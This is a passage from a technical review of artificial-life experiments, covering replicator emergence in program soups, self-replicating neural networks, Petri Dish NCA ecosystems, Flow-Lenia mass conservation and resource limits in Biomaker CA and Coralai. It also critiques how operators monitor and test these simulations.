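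The data from Knierim and colleagues contain two further candidates. In their main version of BFF, the share of bytes changed per interaction rose from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 before the takeover, though other versions showed no such rise. The mixture of bytes looks more promising. Random programs made with the soup's mixture from shortly before a takeover were 17 times as likely to be replicators as programs made with equal proportions of each byte. An operator could measure the current mixture at intervals, generate random programs from it, and count the replicators. The count would estimate how favourable conditions had become for replicators, but someone would first have to check what the count looks like in soups that are never taken over.

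The programming language also affects how likely replicators are to arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw them arise in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. A random BFF program has about a 1 in 29 million chance of being a replicator, similar to the chance of guessing three particular bytes. The chance of guessing 25 particular bytes is about 1 in 10^60. Other strings would also work, so the true odds are better than that, but they are still far worse than in BFF.

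This gives an operator a rough estimate before the soup is started, but the estimate will be too low if a shorter replicator exists that nobody has found. It also does not cover replicators brought in from outside. In a SUBLEQ soup, copies of an inserted replicator often took over quickly.

### Networks that rewrite one another

In soups of neural networks, a "self-replicator" is a network that outputs its own weights. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, trained a network of 20,100 weights to do this. It received the position of one weight at a time and had to output that weight's value. The loss was the sum of the squared errors:

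L = Σ (f(c) − w_c)²

where f(c) is the output for position c and w_c is the weight there. A network whose weights are all zero gets a perfect score, because it outputs zero everywhere. Chang and Lipson call this the trivial solution. Ordinary training reduced the loss from 90 to 32, which left an average error of 0.04 per weight, so the copy was still rough. They got their best result by alternating training with "regeneration", in which the network's outputs replace its weights. When the network also had to classify handwritten digits, training improved the classification at the expense of replication.

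Later experiments feed the network its weights as well as their positions. In the smallest possible case, the network has a single weight w and multiplies its input by w. Given its own weight, it outputs w², so it reproduces itself exactly only if w² = w, which gives two fixed points, 0 and 1. If the output replaces the weight ten times in a row, a weight of 0.9 shrinks to about 10^-47 and a weight of 1.01 grows to about 27,000. Any small error is therefore enough to move the weight away from the useful fixed point at 1.

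Self-replication training instead treats the weight's present value v as both the input and the correct output, and adjusts w so that w × v gets closer to v. From any positive start, small adjustments move w towards 1. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (Illium, Zorn and colleagues, 2022) summarises the same pattern in larger networks. Repeatedly replacing the weights with the outputs leads to zero or infinity, while self-replication training usually leads to non-trivial fixed points, accurate to within 10^-7.

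The one-weight case also shows that these replicators do not have to spread. If a network with w = 1 rewrites another network with weight m, the result is 1 × m = m, so the other network does not change. A soup in which every network passes the replication test may therefore just have stopped changing, and an operator has to watch for instability as well as for copies.

In the surprise-minimising soup, Zorn and colleagues tried to achieve stability without training the networks to replicate. Each of the ten networks learned to predict what its weights would become if a partner attacked it, and the prediction error was its "surprise". As long as no network actually attacked another, the networks developed steadily. When they also had to estimate how well a partner could replicate, they drifted apart, and one soup had almost diverged by step 7,000.

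Zorn and colleagues then added a "catalyst", a network that attacked other networks at random but never changed. Its attacks pushed their weights into the same region, where the networks could predict one another more easily. The soup became stable, and the networks became better at replicating themselves.

In the last experiment, the catalyst slowly trained itself to replicate. The other networks followed its changing weights and were still together after 50,000 steps, but all had diverged by step 500,000. Zorn and colleagues suspect that the catalyst had become so accurate that its attacks no longer moved the others, as with w = 1. If so, the catalyst's replication score would have kept improving until the failure, making it a misleading measure of the soup's stability.

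Zorn, Altmann and colleagues later gave the networks in a soup a task outside their own weights. In *Self-Adaptive Robustness of Applied Neural-Network-Soups*, they placed ten networks in three-dimensional space and trained each to move to the midpoint of other networks chosen at random. With an attack probability of only 0.1% per network per step, the weights of all ten collapsed to a single point, similar to the trivial solution. Self-replication training helped prevent the collapse, but the networks kept moving around.

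The researchers then let each network adjust how often it trained for replication and for positioning:

new rate = old rate + loss × (r − 0.5), clipped to between 0 and 1

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. With a rate of 0.1 and a loss of 0.4, r = 0.9 raises the rate to 0.26, while r = 0.2 lowers it to 0. The formula therefore moves the rate in a random direction, making large changes while the loss is high and almost none once the loss is low.

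In an example run with attacks, seven networks soon settled. Attacks disturbed the other three, whose rates rose again, and one of them never settled. A high rate could show an operator which networks are unstable. The evidence that self-adjustment protects a soup is weaker, because the comparison with fixed rates averaged only three runs per setting, all without attacks.

### A world without predefined individuals

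All these tests assume we know where one individual ends and the next begins. Gregor and Besse hoped that larger organisms, made of many neural elements, would form and reproduce on their own in their grid world.

Their working version does not go that far, as they acknowledge. Copying is a built-in action, so single cells can replicate from the start and there is no first replicator to detect. The simulation also adds new random networks whenever fewer than 10% of the cells are alive, so a recovering population is not always evidence of successful reproduction.

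In a simpler version, 1,600 networks moved around a grid and needed no energy to survive. Networks with more energy could copy their weights onto those with less, and networks that collected energy still spread, although nothing rewarded them for collecting it.

To follow the different kinds of network, Gregor and Besse picked three weights at random and displayed them as red, green and blue, so that closely related cells had similar colours. Gregor and Besse used these colours to recognise the two coexisting species, and a third in an area with fewer chemicals. But the colours can't show whether a group of cells reproduces as a unit, which would be the sign of a larger organism. Ecological measures of diversity have a similar limit, because someone must first decide what to count.

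Agüera y Arcas and colleagues faced the same problem when they replaced the separate programs with one long tape of 65,536 bytes. Any stretch of the tape can be a replicator, so there is no obvious candidate to test. High-order entropy still worked, because measuring it doesn't require knowing where a replicator begins and ends. In a run with a version of the language Forth, it rose a little within seconds, when short-lived replicators filled parts of the tape. It then rose abruptly after about a minute, when more capable replicators took over.

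## Intervening in an ecosystem that keeps learning

The programs in a soup change because they overwrite one another. In Petri Dish NCA, gradient descent keeps changing the species for as long as the simulation runs. Adjusting a setting there affects the grid immediately and also affects what the networks learn afterwards. The full effect may take hundreds of steps to appear, and some of it may remain after the old setting returns.

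### How species divide up a cell

Ivy Zhang, Sebastian Risi and Luke Darlow built Petri Dish NCA at Sakana AI in 2025. They ran up to 15 species on grids of 256 × 256 cells. Each species is a neural network with up to about 500,000 parameters. Each cell holds attack, defence and hidden channels. At every step, each network outputs proposed changes to the cells where its species is alive and to their neighbours. A fixed list of numbers, called the environment, serves as another proposed change in every cell.

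Where proposals meet, the simulation scores them by cosine similarity. If species A and B both want a cell, the score of A is

score(A) = similarity(attack of A, defence of B) + similarity(attack of A, defence of the environment)

A species' own defence doesn't appear in its score and helps only by lowering the scores of others.

The next step, called softmax, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

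share(i) = exp(score(i) / τ) / sum of exp(score(j) / τ) over all competitors j

The number τ is the *temperature*. If three competing species have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 and the temperature is 1, the exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1.00, so the shares are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The survival threshold is 0.4, so only the first species stays alive in the cell, and it receives the shares of the other two. All three still influence the cell's contents, because the simulation blends their proposed changes in the original proportions.

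At a temperature of 0.1, the same scores give shares of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. Low temperatures also magnify narrow leads. Two species with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 get shares of 0.52 and 0.48 at a temperature of 1, and both survive. At 0.1, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, so only the leader survives, and the other species takes over the cell as soon as the scores swap.

Because the shares add up to 1, a threshold of 0.4 lets at most two species live in the same cell, and any threshold of 0.5 or more allows only one.

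Each species learns by reducing its own loss:

L = −log(total aliveness of the species over the grid)

One extra cell lowers this loss by about 0.1 for a species with 10 cells but only 0.001 for one with 1,000, so small species have a stronger incentive to grow. The loss never rewards a species for giving up territory.

### Saving, branching and comparing

Darlow's *Digital Ecosystems* runs a modified version of this system in a web browser. The operator can save a world at an interesting moment, change something, and compare the result with another run from the same save. The operator can adjust more than 40 settings without a restart, draw walls, and erase parts of the grid. A timeline shows each change alongside the species' populations.

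A save has to contain more than the grid. Darlow's saves also hold the networks' weights, every setting and the optimiser's stored data. The optimiser uses gradients to update the weights, and many optimisers keep a record of earlier gradients. Without that record, the restored species would look the same but learn differently. The platform also saves the world automatically every 500 steps and returns to the latest save if the calculation fails numerically.

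Darlow's version has several features that keep all species alive. The loss favours the weakest species, rare species get a bonus in competition, and the simulation replants any species that has nearly disappeared. All the experiments used five species.

### Settings that depend on the route taken

In Darlow's version, a species' aliveness in a cell is its share multiplied by a *growth gate*:

gate = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(m − θ)))

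Here m is the species' highest aliveness in the surrounding 3 × 3 block, θ is the survival threshold, and k sets how steep the gate is. With θ = 0.5 and the default k = 20, the gate is 0.88 when m is 0.6 and 0.12 when m is 0.4, so a species is either well established or almost absent. With k = 5, the same values of m give 0.62 and 0.38, so partial occupation can last.

Darlow started a world at k = 17.5, let territories form, and then lowered k in small steps. Between 4.9 and 4.6, solid territories gave way to textures that kept rearranging themselves. Pockets of a rival appeared and dissolved inside some species, while other species kept a stable core with shifting borders. Changes in k of only 0.1 to 0.3 altered the kind of behaviour. Darlow calls this band the *edge of chaos*, the range of settings between frozen order and structureless noise where varied and lasting patterns occur.

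A world that started with k at about 5 or below collapsed before any species could establish itself. The gate's formula suggests a reason. In the middle of a uniform patch, m is the same as the species' own aliveness a, so a can settle only where

a = share × gate(a)

Darlow's run had θ = 0.51. At k = 17.5, the equation has a solution with high aliveness if the species' share is above about 0.71. At k = 4.8 this threshold is about 0.98, and below about k = 4.4 even a share of 1 is not enough. A species that has not yet learned to win such large shares would lose its cells, while a trained one might keep them. This calculation ignores borders and several other parts of the simulation, but it predicts that solid territories disappear close to the value of k at which Darlow saw them disappear.

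If that is right, the world survives at k = 4.8 more because of what its networks have learned than because of the territory they already hold. A save stores the networks and the grid separately, so an experimenter could test this by putting trained networks on a freshly seeded grid and untrained networks on a settled one. If the learning does matter more, an operator might need to keep only the trained weights to recover from a collapse.

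Darlow also changed the survival threshold in stages. For 500 steps it was 0.2, and the species mixed closely. As it rose to 0.51, they separated into territories with clean borders. When it then dropped to 0.39, some pairs of former neighbours began to share ground in checkerboard-like patterns. A second world, held at 0.39 for all 2,000 steps, developed similar patterns by about step 1,500, so sharing did not require the earlier threshold changes. Most of the sharing involved one pair of species in the first world and several pairs in the second. With only one run of each kind, that difference could be chance, and Darlow claims only that cycling the threshold "appears to bias which species cooperate".

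A strict threshold can also hide activity from an observer. At a temperature of 0.1, the species' scores were so close that the winner of a cell changed at almost every step. The grid flickered with a threshold of 0.1, but with a threshold of 0.8, small territories formed and lasted for thousands of steps. Darlow attributes this to the strict threshold removing cells that a species wins only briefly. An operator who watches only the territories could therefore mistake nearly tied competitors for securely established ones. Recording the gap between the two highest scores in each cell would reveal the difference.

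### Changing how the species learn

Experimenters can control an ecosystem that learns online by changing its learning procedure, an option they don't have with a fixed rule. Darlow ran three optimisers from the same saved state, each at a low and a high learning rate.

| Optimiser | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | stable territories | much the same |
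| Gradient descent with momentum | species take turns dominating | one species permanently locked out |
| Adam | one species' territory swings about ninefold within some 200 steps | one species briefly takes about 75% of the grid, then collapses |

Darlow suggests an explanation for these patterns. Momentum keeps the weights moving in the direction of earlier changes, so a species that has just overtaken a rival keeps adapting to that rival's old strategy and overshoots, which gives a third species an opening. Adam makes larger changes, relative to the gradient, when recent gradients have been small, so a small disturbance after a quiet period can cause a very large update. Both accounts are plausible, but testing them would require measuring the updates during a change of leader.

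The low and high rates were the extremes of each optimiser's usable range, so the table does not compare the optimisers at equal rates. But the results suggest that anyone who wants a stable ecosystem should look at the learning settings before changing the rules of competition.

### Cutting and erasing walls

An experimenter can change the surroundings without changing the learning procedure or the rules of competition. Darlow painted walls on a 200 × 200 grid and seeded the five species by hand. They filled the available space within about 350 steps, and most of their borders followed the walls. Around step 550, Darlow erased part of a wall. The nearest species spread quickly through the gap and temporarily dominated the area behind it, but the others pushed back over the next 400 steps. Around step 2,100, Darlow erased both walls and living cells in two broad strokes. One species took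 most of the cleared ground at first, and its competitors grew back within about 70 steps.

Darlow credits the balancing part of the loss with slowing the invaders in both cases, so the recovery is evidence about the combined effect of the species and the added support.

In every run with walls, the species also tended to grow along them. Darlow suspects that the networks learned to use walls as protection, but acknowledges a simpler explanation. Species can spread only to neighbouring cells, so a wall holds a border in place whether or not the networks have learned to use it. Running the same map with learning switched off, from both trained and untrained weights, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

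### How much a branch can prove

Two runs from the same save can diverge even if nobody changes anything. Browser graphics code does not always perform its arithmetic in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that can grow. After 94 steps, roughly 26% of the cells, mostly at contested borders, belonged to different species in two of Darlow's reruns. For comparison, two unrelated maps with five equally common species would differ in about 80% of their cells.

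Darlow judges the reported effects to be well above this level of noise. That seems reasonable when a species captures three-quarters of the grid, but less so for which pair shares territory. An operator can measure the noise by rerunning each save several times with the change and several times without it. The effect is convincing if the two groups differ from each other by more than the runs within each group do. Total populations may also be more repeatable than maps, because gains and losses along a border can cancel out.

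Even a hundred simulations branched from one saved state all share a single history of learning up to that point. *Neuroevolution Arena* trained neural controllers under six conditions, with three independent runs per condition, then froze the controllers and made them compete. It compared each of the 15 pairs of conditions three times, using a different training run each time, and the same condition came out ahead all three times for only four pairs. The surroundings also affected the results. When the same two controllers competed in three different settings, one of them won all three contests in only 17 of 45 cases. Although the study included 198 simulations, it counts only three independent runs per condition.

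The evidence from *Digital Ecosystems* is exploratory, as Darlow acknowledges. The case studies are qualitative, the growth-gate result comes from a single run, and only six of the more than 40 settings varied. Saving and branching is a good way to find an effect worth testing, but researchers would have to start again from new random weights to estimate how often the effect occurs.

### Searching for worlds that stay active

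In *Evolving Many Worlds*, Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) automated part of this exploration. They report that Petri Dish worlds often freeze, turn to noise or end with one species in control. Their method, PBT-NCA, runs 30 worlds in parallel for 500 rounds of 12 steps each, during which the species compete and learn as usual.

Every fifth round, the program discards the lowest-scoring quarter of the worlds and replaces them with copies of high-scoring ones. Each copy includes the grid, the networks and the optimiser's data, so it continues an existing history. The program may then change the copy's settings, such as the learning rate, and it adds a little random noise to the weights. A world's score is the sum of two parts:

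- **Novelty.** The program summarises the world by each species' average share of the living mass, how much that share varies, and how quickly it changes. It does the same for the environment and adds two measures of the world as a whole. The novelty score is the average distance from this summary to the eight most similar ones in an archive of earlier worlds.
- **Image diversity.** DINOv2, a neural network that converts images into lists of numbers, processes frames from every world. The score is the median distance between a world's frames and those of the other worlds at the same moments.

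A behaviour scores lower as it becomes common, so the search keeps moving towards new ones rather than towards a fixed target, as it would with a text prompt in ASAL. Averaged over three runs, the score fell at first and then rose steadily, and worlds with more species kept more of their novelty late in the search. Berdica and colleagues describe travelling spirals, clusters that shoot out groups of cells, and large shapes that drift across the grid.

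PBT-NCA was compared with two baselines. Petri Dish NCA with its original fixed settings produced noise, and random settings with the same amount of computing produced some regular cycles. The comparison relies on example frames, so it does not show how often each method produces something interesting.

The score can also rise for uninteresting reasons. The summary lists the species separately, so a world where species 1 holds 80% of the living mass counts as far from one where species 2 does, even if they differ only in their labels. The archive drops its oldest entries when full, so a behaviour it has dropped can count as new again. Matching up species before comparing worlds, and keeping the full archive for evaluation, would address both problems.

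The search also favoured high learning rates and small batches, which make learning faster and noisier. Berdica and colleagues suggest that this prevents stagnation. Faster, noisier learning also makes the system harder for the operator to predict.

### What the monitoring measures miss

To check whether their worlds stayed at the edge of chaos, Berdica and colleagues used two measures. *Ecological persistence* is the fraction of frames in which several species coexist:

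EP = (number of frames with H > 0.1 × log₂ N) / (number of frames)

N is the number of species and H is the entropy of their shares. H is zero if one species has everything and log₂ N if all shares are equal. For seven species, the maximum is 2.81 bits and the cut-off is 0.28 bits. Persistence was about 1.0 throughout the search, meaning that nearly every frame passed.

The cut-off is very low. If entropy describes the species' shares of the whole grid, a world passes when one species holds 96% and the other six share the rest, or when two species are equally common and five are extinct. The average entropy of about 2.3 bits is more informative, because it is equivalent to about five equally common species. But neither figure distinguishes a varied ecosystem from noise, in which the species would also be about equally common, or from a frozen world with several species.

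Persistence in this population also does not show how long a world would last if left alone, because the program keeps removing low-scoring worlds. Berdica and colleagues could measure that by copying worlds from the final round and running them for thousands of steps with no replacements.

The second measure, *effective complexity*, is meant to detect both order and noise:

C = H' × (1 − compressed size / original size)

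H' is the entropy of the grid on a scale from 0 to 1. The score should be zero for a uniform grid, because H' is zero, and for noise, because noise should not compress. The average score for worlds with seven species was about 0.21, with a spread of 0.05.

A score of 0.21 is hard to interpret. Seven equal stripes, one for each species, have the maximum entropy and compress to almost nothing, so this static pattern would score close to 1. High-order entropy has the same weakness. The score is 0.21 when entropy and compression ratio are both 0.7, and also when both are 0.3. The score of zero for noise depends on how the program stores the grid. If each cell takes one byte, random cells with seven possible values compress to about 35% of their original size, and the score would be about 0.65 unless the program corrects for this.

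A better baseline would be the score of the same frame with its cells shuffled. Shuffling keeps each species' share but destroys the spatial arrangement, so the difference between the two scores reflects the arrangement alone. The measure also uses only one frame at a time, so it cannot detect motion. With software that can replay a run exactly, an experimenter could test for the edge of chaos by changing a few cells in a copy of a world and tracking how far the difference spreads. The difference should fade in a frozen world and spread quickly in a chaotic one.

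A test that every world passes or every world fails can't rank them. In *Neuroevolution Arena*, a population counted as recovered if it reached 5,000 cells within 1,000 steps of losing 97% of its members. None recovered in 54 tests, although 50 populations were still alive. Training fitness was not a good substitute. With the smaller of two network designs, controllers trained by evolution alone had less than half the training fitness of those trained by both evolution and reinforcement learning, yet they won 11 of their 15 comparisons, more than any other group.

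For routine monitoring, separate records are safer than a single score. They should include each species' population, how many cells pass from one species to another per step, how often the simulation replants a species, and how quickly the weights change. The operator could also put a frozen copy of a species from 1,000 steps ago into a copy of the present world. If the old version loses where the current one wins, the species has adapted to its present competitors.

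### Do the species coexist?

*A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) describes a steady state in which every species keeps a positive population without outside interference. Worlds in *Digital Ecosystems* keep their species for thousands of steps, but the simulation interferes in three ways.

First, the loss has terms that concentrate learning on the weakest species and reward equal populations. The formula gives a single loss for all five species, whereas each species in the original system had its own. Secondly, a rare species receives a competition bonus of

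10 × 0.4 × (1/5 − p)

where p is its share of the population. The bonus for a nearly extinct species is close to 0.8. At a temperature of 1, this multiplies its share relative to a rival without a bonus by about 2.2. Thirdly, if a species' total aliveness falls below 1, the simulation plants five new seed cells.

Darlow correctly describes the result as coexistence "under an immigration floor, not emergent stability". When introducing the platform, however, Darlow credited gradient descent with stabilising the system, because species that overextend "get pushed back by the loss". The original loss does not push them back, since it always rewards more territory. The stabilising effect probably comes more from the balancing terms than from learning itself, and running the world with the original loss would test this.

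Some evidence suggests that species may die out without support. Sakana AI mentions early extinctions in the original system and suggests training the species briefly before a run to prevent them. In *Neuroevolution Arena*, which had no emergency replanting, eight of nine contests between six types of controller ended with only one type alive. The same could happen in Petri Dish NCA, but these results are not enough to predict it, because the two systems differ in many ways and the controllers in *Neuroevolution Arena* did not learn during the contests.

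Support is not always necessary, though. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, studied three species with fixed rules, each beating one of the others and losing to the third. All three survived when individuals moved little, but biodiversity disappeared above a critical mobility. According to the review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), the species form spirals that grow with mobility, and diversity is lost when the spirals outgrow the grid. Petri Dish worlds with three species also produced spirals. If they work in the same way, coexistence could continue with learning switched off but fail on a smaller grid, and both predictions are easy to check.

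A more general test, common in ecology, is to make one species rare while the others are settled and see whether it increases. *Characterizing a stable five-species microbial community for use in experimental evolution* reports such a test with five species of bacteria. It tested each species as the invader of all 15 combinations of the other four, and the invader increased significantly in 71 of the 75 cases.

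The same experiment would work in a saved digital world. The operator would switch off the replanting, the bonus and the balancing terms, reduce one species to a few cells, and record its growth over many repeats. Leaving the bonus on would favour the species being tested, because it exists to help rare species. The operator should also repeat the test with learning frozen. If a species recovers only with learning switched on, coexistence depends on continuous adaptation, and an operator who freezes the networks to make the world safer could cause an extinction. Clark and colleagues add that coexistence is not guaranteed even if every species can recover from rarity, particularly in communities with many species. The operator therefore still needs to run the world for a long time with all these supports switched off.

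### Do they cooperate?

Sakana AI's *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, which announced the original system, lists "spontaneous cooperation" among the system's behaviours. The evidence is that some pairs of species form structured patterns together, and some pairs' territories grow and shrink at the same time. Darlow uses "cooperation" for the checkerboard patterns that appeared when the survival threshold dropped from 0.51 to 0.39.

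All these observations have simpler explanations. Species compete for a fixed amount of space, so if one species shrinks from 60% of the grid to 40%, two others can both grow from 20% to 30% without helping each other. The change in threshold matters even more, because only one species can be alive in a cell at 0.51, while two can at 0.39. This change alone would produce some sharing along the old borders, and Darlow's balancing loss encourages it further.

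Biologists use a stricter definition of cooperation. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, require that a behaviour benefits another individual and that natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung feeds beetles, but elephants do not produce it for that reason, so it is not cooperation. For a learning system, the equivalent question is whether a species learned to behave in a certain way because doing so helps its partner.

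Interleaved territory can be evidence of cooperation under the right conditions. In *Strong inter-population cooperation leads to partner intermixing in microbial communities*, Momeni, Brileya and colleagues (2013) engineered two strains of yeast that each supplied a nutrient the other needed. As the community grew upwards, the strains formed alternating patches. Strains that only competed formed separate columns, and when just one strain benefited from the other, it ended up covering its supplier. But when the researchers started with a dense mixture, even strains that did not cooperate were thoroughly mixed above the starting area. In that case, the researchers could tell whether the strains cooperated only at the edges, where the yeast had grown onto new ground.

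Darlow's eraser could create new ground of this kind. An experimenter could clear an area beside two species that share territory and see whether they interleave as they fill it. Repeating the test at the same threshold with two species that had stayed apart, as a control, would show how much sharing the rules produce by themselves.

Removing a partner would be a more direct test. The experimenter would delete one member of the pair in some copies of the same saved world, and in other copies delete an unrelated species of the same size next to the survivor. Losing an ordinary competitor should help the survivor. If losing the partner makes the survivor shrink or grow more slowly, and the same happens when the roles are swapped, the two benefit each other. The balancing terms have to be off, and freezing the networks at first would separate the immediate effect from later adaptation.

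Mutual benefit is not enough to meet West and Griffin's definition of cooperation, since it could be a by-product. They recommend comparing strains that differ only in the supposedly cooperative behaviour. If the behaviour is cooperative, groups with it should grow better than groups without it when the two are kept apart, but individuals without it should have the advantage when the two are mixed, because they receive the benefit without giving up any growth to provide it. Applying this test to Petri Dish NCA would require identifying the helpful behaviour, such as a weaker attack on the partner, and then making a version of the species that lacks it.

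Retraining could then show why the behaviour arises. If a species stops attacking its partner only in worlds where the partner can return the benefit, that would be good evidence that the benefit caused the learning. The original system is better for this test because it uses separate losses. With Darlow's shared loss, gradient descent can teach a strong species to give way to a weak one only because the designers rewarded equal populations.

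## Building limits into the world

The balancing terms in *Digital Ecosystems* protect weak species only by changing what the networks learn. A wall works regardless of what they learn, because the simulation lets nothing grow there. An operator can write other limits into the simulated physics in the same way. The aim is to guarantee an *invariant*, a statement that stays true after every update, whatever rule the units follow. Conservation of mass is a good example because the proof is short and the effect on the patterns is easy to see.

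### Moving matter instead of creating it

In ordinary Lenia, each cell raises or lowers its own value, and nothing keeps the total steady. A pattern may grow until it fills the whole grid or shrink until it disappears. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2022) instead treats a cell's value as an amount of matter, which can move to other cells but cannot appear or vanish.

Flow-Lenia calculates Lenia's growth map U as before, but uses it as a map of where matter should go. With one channel, the flow in each cell is

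F = (1 − α) ∇U − α ∇A

α = (A / critical amount)^n, clipped to the range 0 to 1

Here A is the amount of matter in the cell, ∇U points in the direction U rises fastest, and ∇A points towards denser matter. In a thinly filled cell, α is close to 0 and matter moves towards higher U. In a crowded cell, α is close to 1 and matter moves towards emptier cells. Plantec and colleagues set n to 2, so a cell at half the critical amount has an α of 0.25.

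The simulation then moves each cell's matter a short way along the flow and spreads it over a square 1.3 cells wide. Each cell that the square overlaps receives a share in proportion to the area of overlap.

For example, three cells in a row, a, b and c, might hold 0.26, 0.65 and 0.39 units of matter. The flow moves the matter in a and c towards b by 0.2 of a cell and leaves the matter in b where it is. In one dimension, the square becomes a strip 1.3 cells long. The strip from a covers 0.95 of cell a and 0.35 of cell b, so 0.95/1.3 = 73% of the matter in a stays there and 27% moves to b. The strip from b covers all of b and 0.15 of each neighbour.

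| | Arrives in a | Arrives in b | Arrives in c | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a | 0.190 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.26 |
| From b | 0.075 | 0.500 | 0.075 | 0.65 |
| From c | 0 | 0.105 | 0.285 | 0.39 |
| New amount | 0.265 | 0.675 | 0.360 | 1.30 |

Each row adds up to what the cell held before, because the shares of a strip always add up to 1. The columns contain the same nine numbers, so the new total is also 1.30. A different flow would change the numbers in the table but not the total. In ordinary Lenia, if growth were 1 in all three cells and Δt were 0.1, the total would rise from 1.30 to 1.60 in one step.

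The argument holds for any kernels and growth functions, so it covers every rule that could be trained or evolved in Flow-Lenia. It does depend on the program adding up all the shares. To save time, the program in the journal version, *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025), collects matter only from cells less than five cells away. In *MaCE*, Papadopoulos and Guichard (2025) point out that Flow-Lenia loses mass if the flow is too fast, and that capping the flow to prevent this alters the behaviour.

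Their own method avoids the problem. Each cell divides its matter among the nine cells of its 3 × 3 block by applying softmax to the values of the growth map. Petri Dish NCA uses the same formula to divide up territory. The shares always add up to 1, and matter can move at most one cell per step. A number β, which acts as the inverse of the temperature, sets how strongly the division favours cells with high values, and at β = 0 matter simply spreads out.

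### Runaway growth and solitons

Plantec and colleagues tested how conservation affects the patterns by running 105 random sets of parameters in both Lenia and Flow-Lenia. Each run lasted 150 steps and started from a 40 × 40 patch of random values. In Lenia, most of the patterns either died out or exploded. In Flow-Lenia, most were compact. The rare exceptions, in which matter scattered over the grid, came from settings the researchers had chosen by hand.

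Explosions stop because the total amount of matter is conserved. If the starting patch has an average value of 0.5, it contains 800 units of matter. Spread over a 128 × 128 grid, that comes to about 0.05 per cell, so no pattern can cover the grid at its original density. Conservation alone does not prevent a pattern from spreading out thinly.

The comparison consists of pictures, without a count of each kind of pattern, and 150 steps is short compared with the 5,000 that CARL's solitons in ordinary Lenia had to last. A compact pattern at step 150 may therefore be a soliton or may still be changing. Papadopoulos and Guichard report that their version produces solitons more easily than Flow-Lenia does, but they also judged this by eye, counting any separate pocket of matter that moved around as a soliton.

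Conservation also made it easier to search for useful patterns. Plantec and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for patterns that travel as far as possible in a straight line. In ordinary Lenia, every pattern it produced exploded. The same search in Flow-Lenia found compact creatures that moved, and further searches found some that turned round, got past obstacles or followed a chemical to its source. Because patterns in Flow-Lenia could not explode, the score for distance did not need an extra term for staying in one piece.

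### Patches that carry their own rules

In Flow-Lenia, moving matter can carry a list of weights that set how strongly each kernel affects the growth map wherever the matter is. The later experiments used 45 kernels, so each patch of matter carried 45 weights. The kernels and growth functions are the same everywhere, but differences in the weights are enough to let creatures with different behaviour share a world, which ordinary Lenia does not allow.

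When matter with different lists arrives in one cell, the simulation has to determine which list the cell will use. It can average the lists, but this creates a new list every time different ones meet. It can instead choose one by lottery, giving a list that arrives with m units of matter a weight of exp(m). If 0.5 units arrive with one list and 0.1 units with another, the weights are 1.65 and 1.11, so the first list wins about 60% of the time. All 0.6 units then use the winning list.

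The lottery conserves total mass but doesn't control which species gets it, so one species may lose everything it had in that cell. In a world of 1,024 × 1,024 cells that started with 144 creatures, Plantec and colleagues saw some species take over large areas by converting the matter of others. They also saw creatures made of two species, with one forming a kind of membrane round the other.

### Budgets for plants

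Instead of keeping a total fixed, a world can also make its organisms use up resources to live and grow. *Biomaker CA* (Randazzo and Mordvintsev, 2023) is a grid world of plants that need two nutrients. Roots absorb one from the earth and leaves absorb the other from the air. Every plant cell uses up some of both at each step, and dies if it runs out. Growing a new cell, becoming a root or leaf, and producing a seed all take extra nutrients. Plants past half their maximum age use more and more, so a population can survive only by reproducing.

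Each plant cell runs a small program that takes the cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood as input and outputs requests. The simulation checks each request before carrying it out. A cell may give nutrients to its neighbours but may not take any from them, and an action fails if it needs more nutrients than the cell has. If two cells request actions on the same spot, the simulation picks one at random. Randazzo and Mordvintsev added these checks because the plants' programs might exploit anything that helped them survive. They did not apply the checks to their own code for earth and air.

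Cells at the edges of the world keep producing nutrients, so the total amount changes, but the supply still limits growth. If these sources supply at most 1,000 units of a nutrient per step and each living cell uses at least 0.5, no more than 2,000 cells can survive in the long run. The rules set no similar minimum, so the plants could all die.

Randazzo and Mordvintsev tested four worlds with two kinds of plant program and two kinds of mutation. They ran each combination 16 times for 1,000 steps.

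| World | Conditions | Runs in which all plants died |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | low upkeep, slow ageing | 0% |
| Sideways | the same, but nutrients come from only two corners | 0% |
| Collaboration | high upkeep, almost no ageing | 0–6% |
| Pestilence | maximum age of 300 steps, costly roots and leaves | 44–69% |

When Randazzo and Mordvintsev ran Sideways for 10,000 steps, between 19% and 81% of runs ended in extinction, depending on the combination. This table doesn't show that risk, and Sideways looks as safe in it as Persistence. Dead plants can turn into earth, which slowly changed the landscape even though every individual request had passed the simulation's checks. In one run, the landscape had become a giant heap of earth after about 38,000 steps, and the last plants died soon afterwards.

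Plants that had evolved in Pestilence, the harshest world, went extinct there less often than the original plants. Randazzo and Mordvintsev took 16 plants from a Pestilence run that had survived for 6,200 steps and started a new run from each. Only one of the 16 runs ended in extinction within 1,000 steps, compared with seven of 16 for the original plants. A separate search, which rewarded plants for occupying more cells and penalised extinction, produced a plant that survived all 16 runs, though that result is still compatible with an extinction rate of up to 17%.

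### Overconsumption in Coralai

In Coralai, Barbieux and Canaan let NCA organisms evolve in a world with physics inspired by slime mould. The simulation tracks two quantities, energy and infrastructure, and has a day-night cycle. The first organisms to spread consumed energy faster than the world could replace it, and a mass extinction followed. The population that grew back was more diverse and seemed more resilient. Barbieux and Canaan also describe competition between mobile and stationary organisms.

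The energy limit stopped the greedy organisms from growing forever, but only after they had used up the supply, and other organisms died with them. To avoid the crash, an operator also needs to limit how fast each organism can consume energy.

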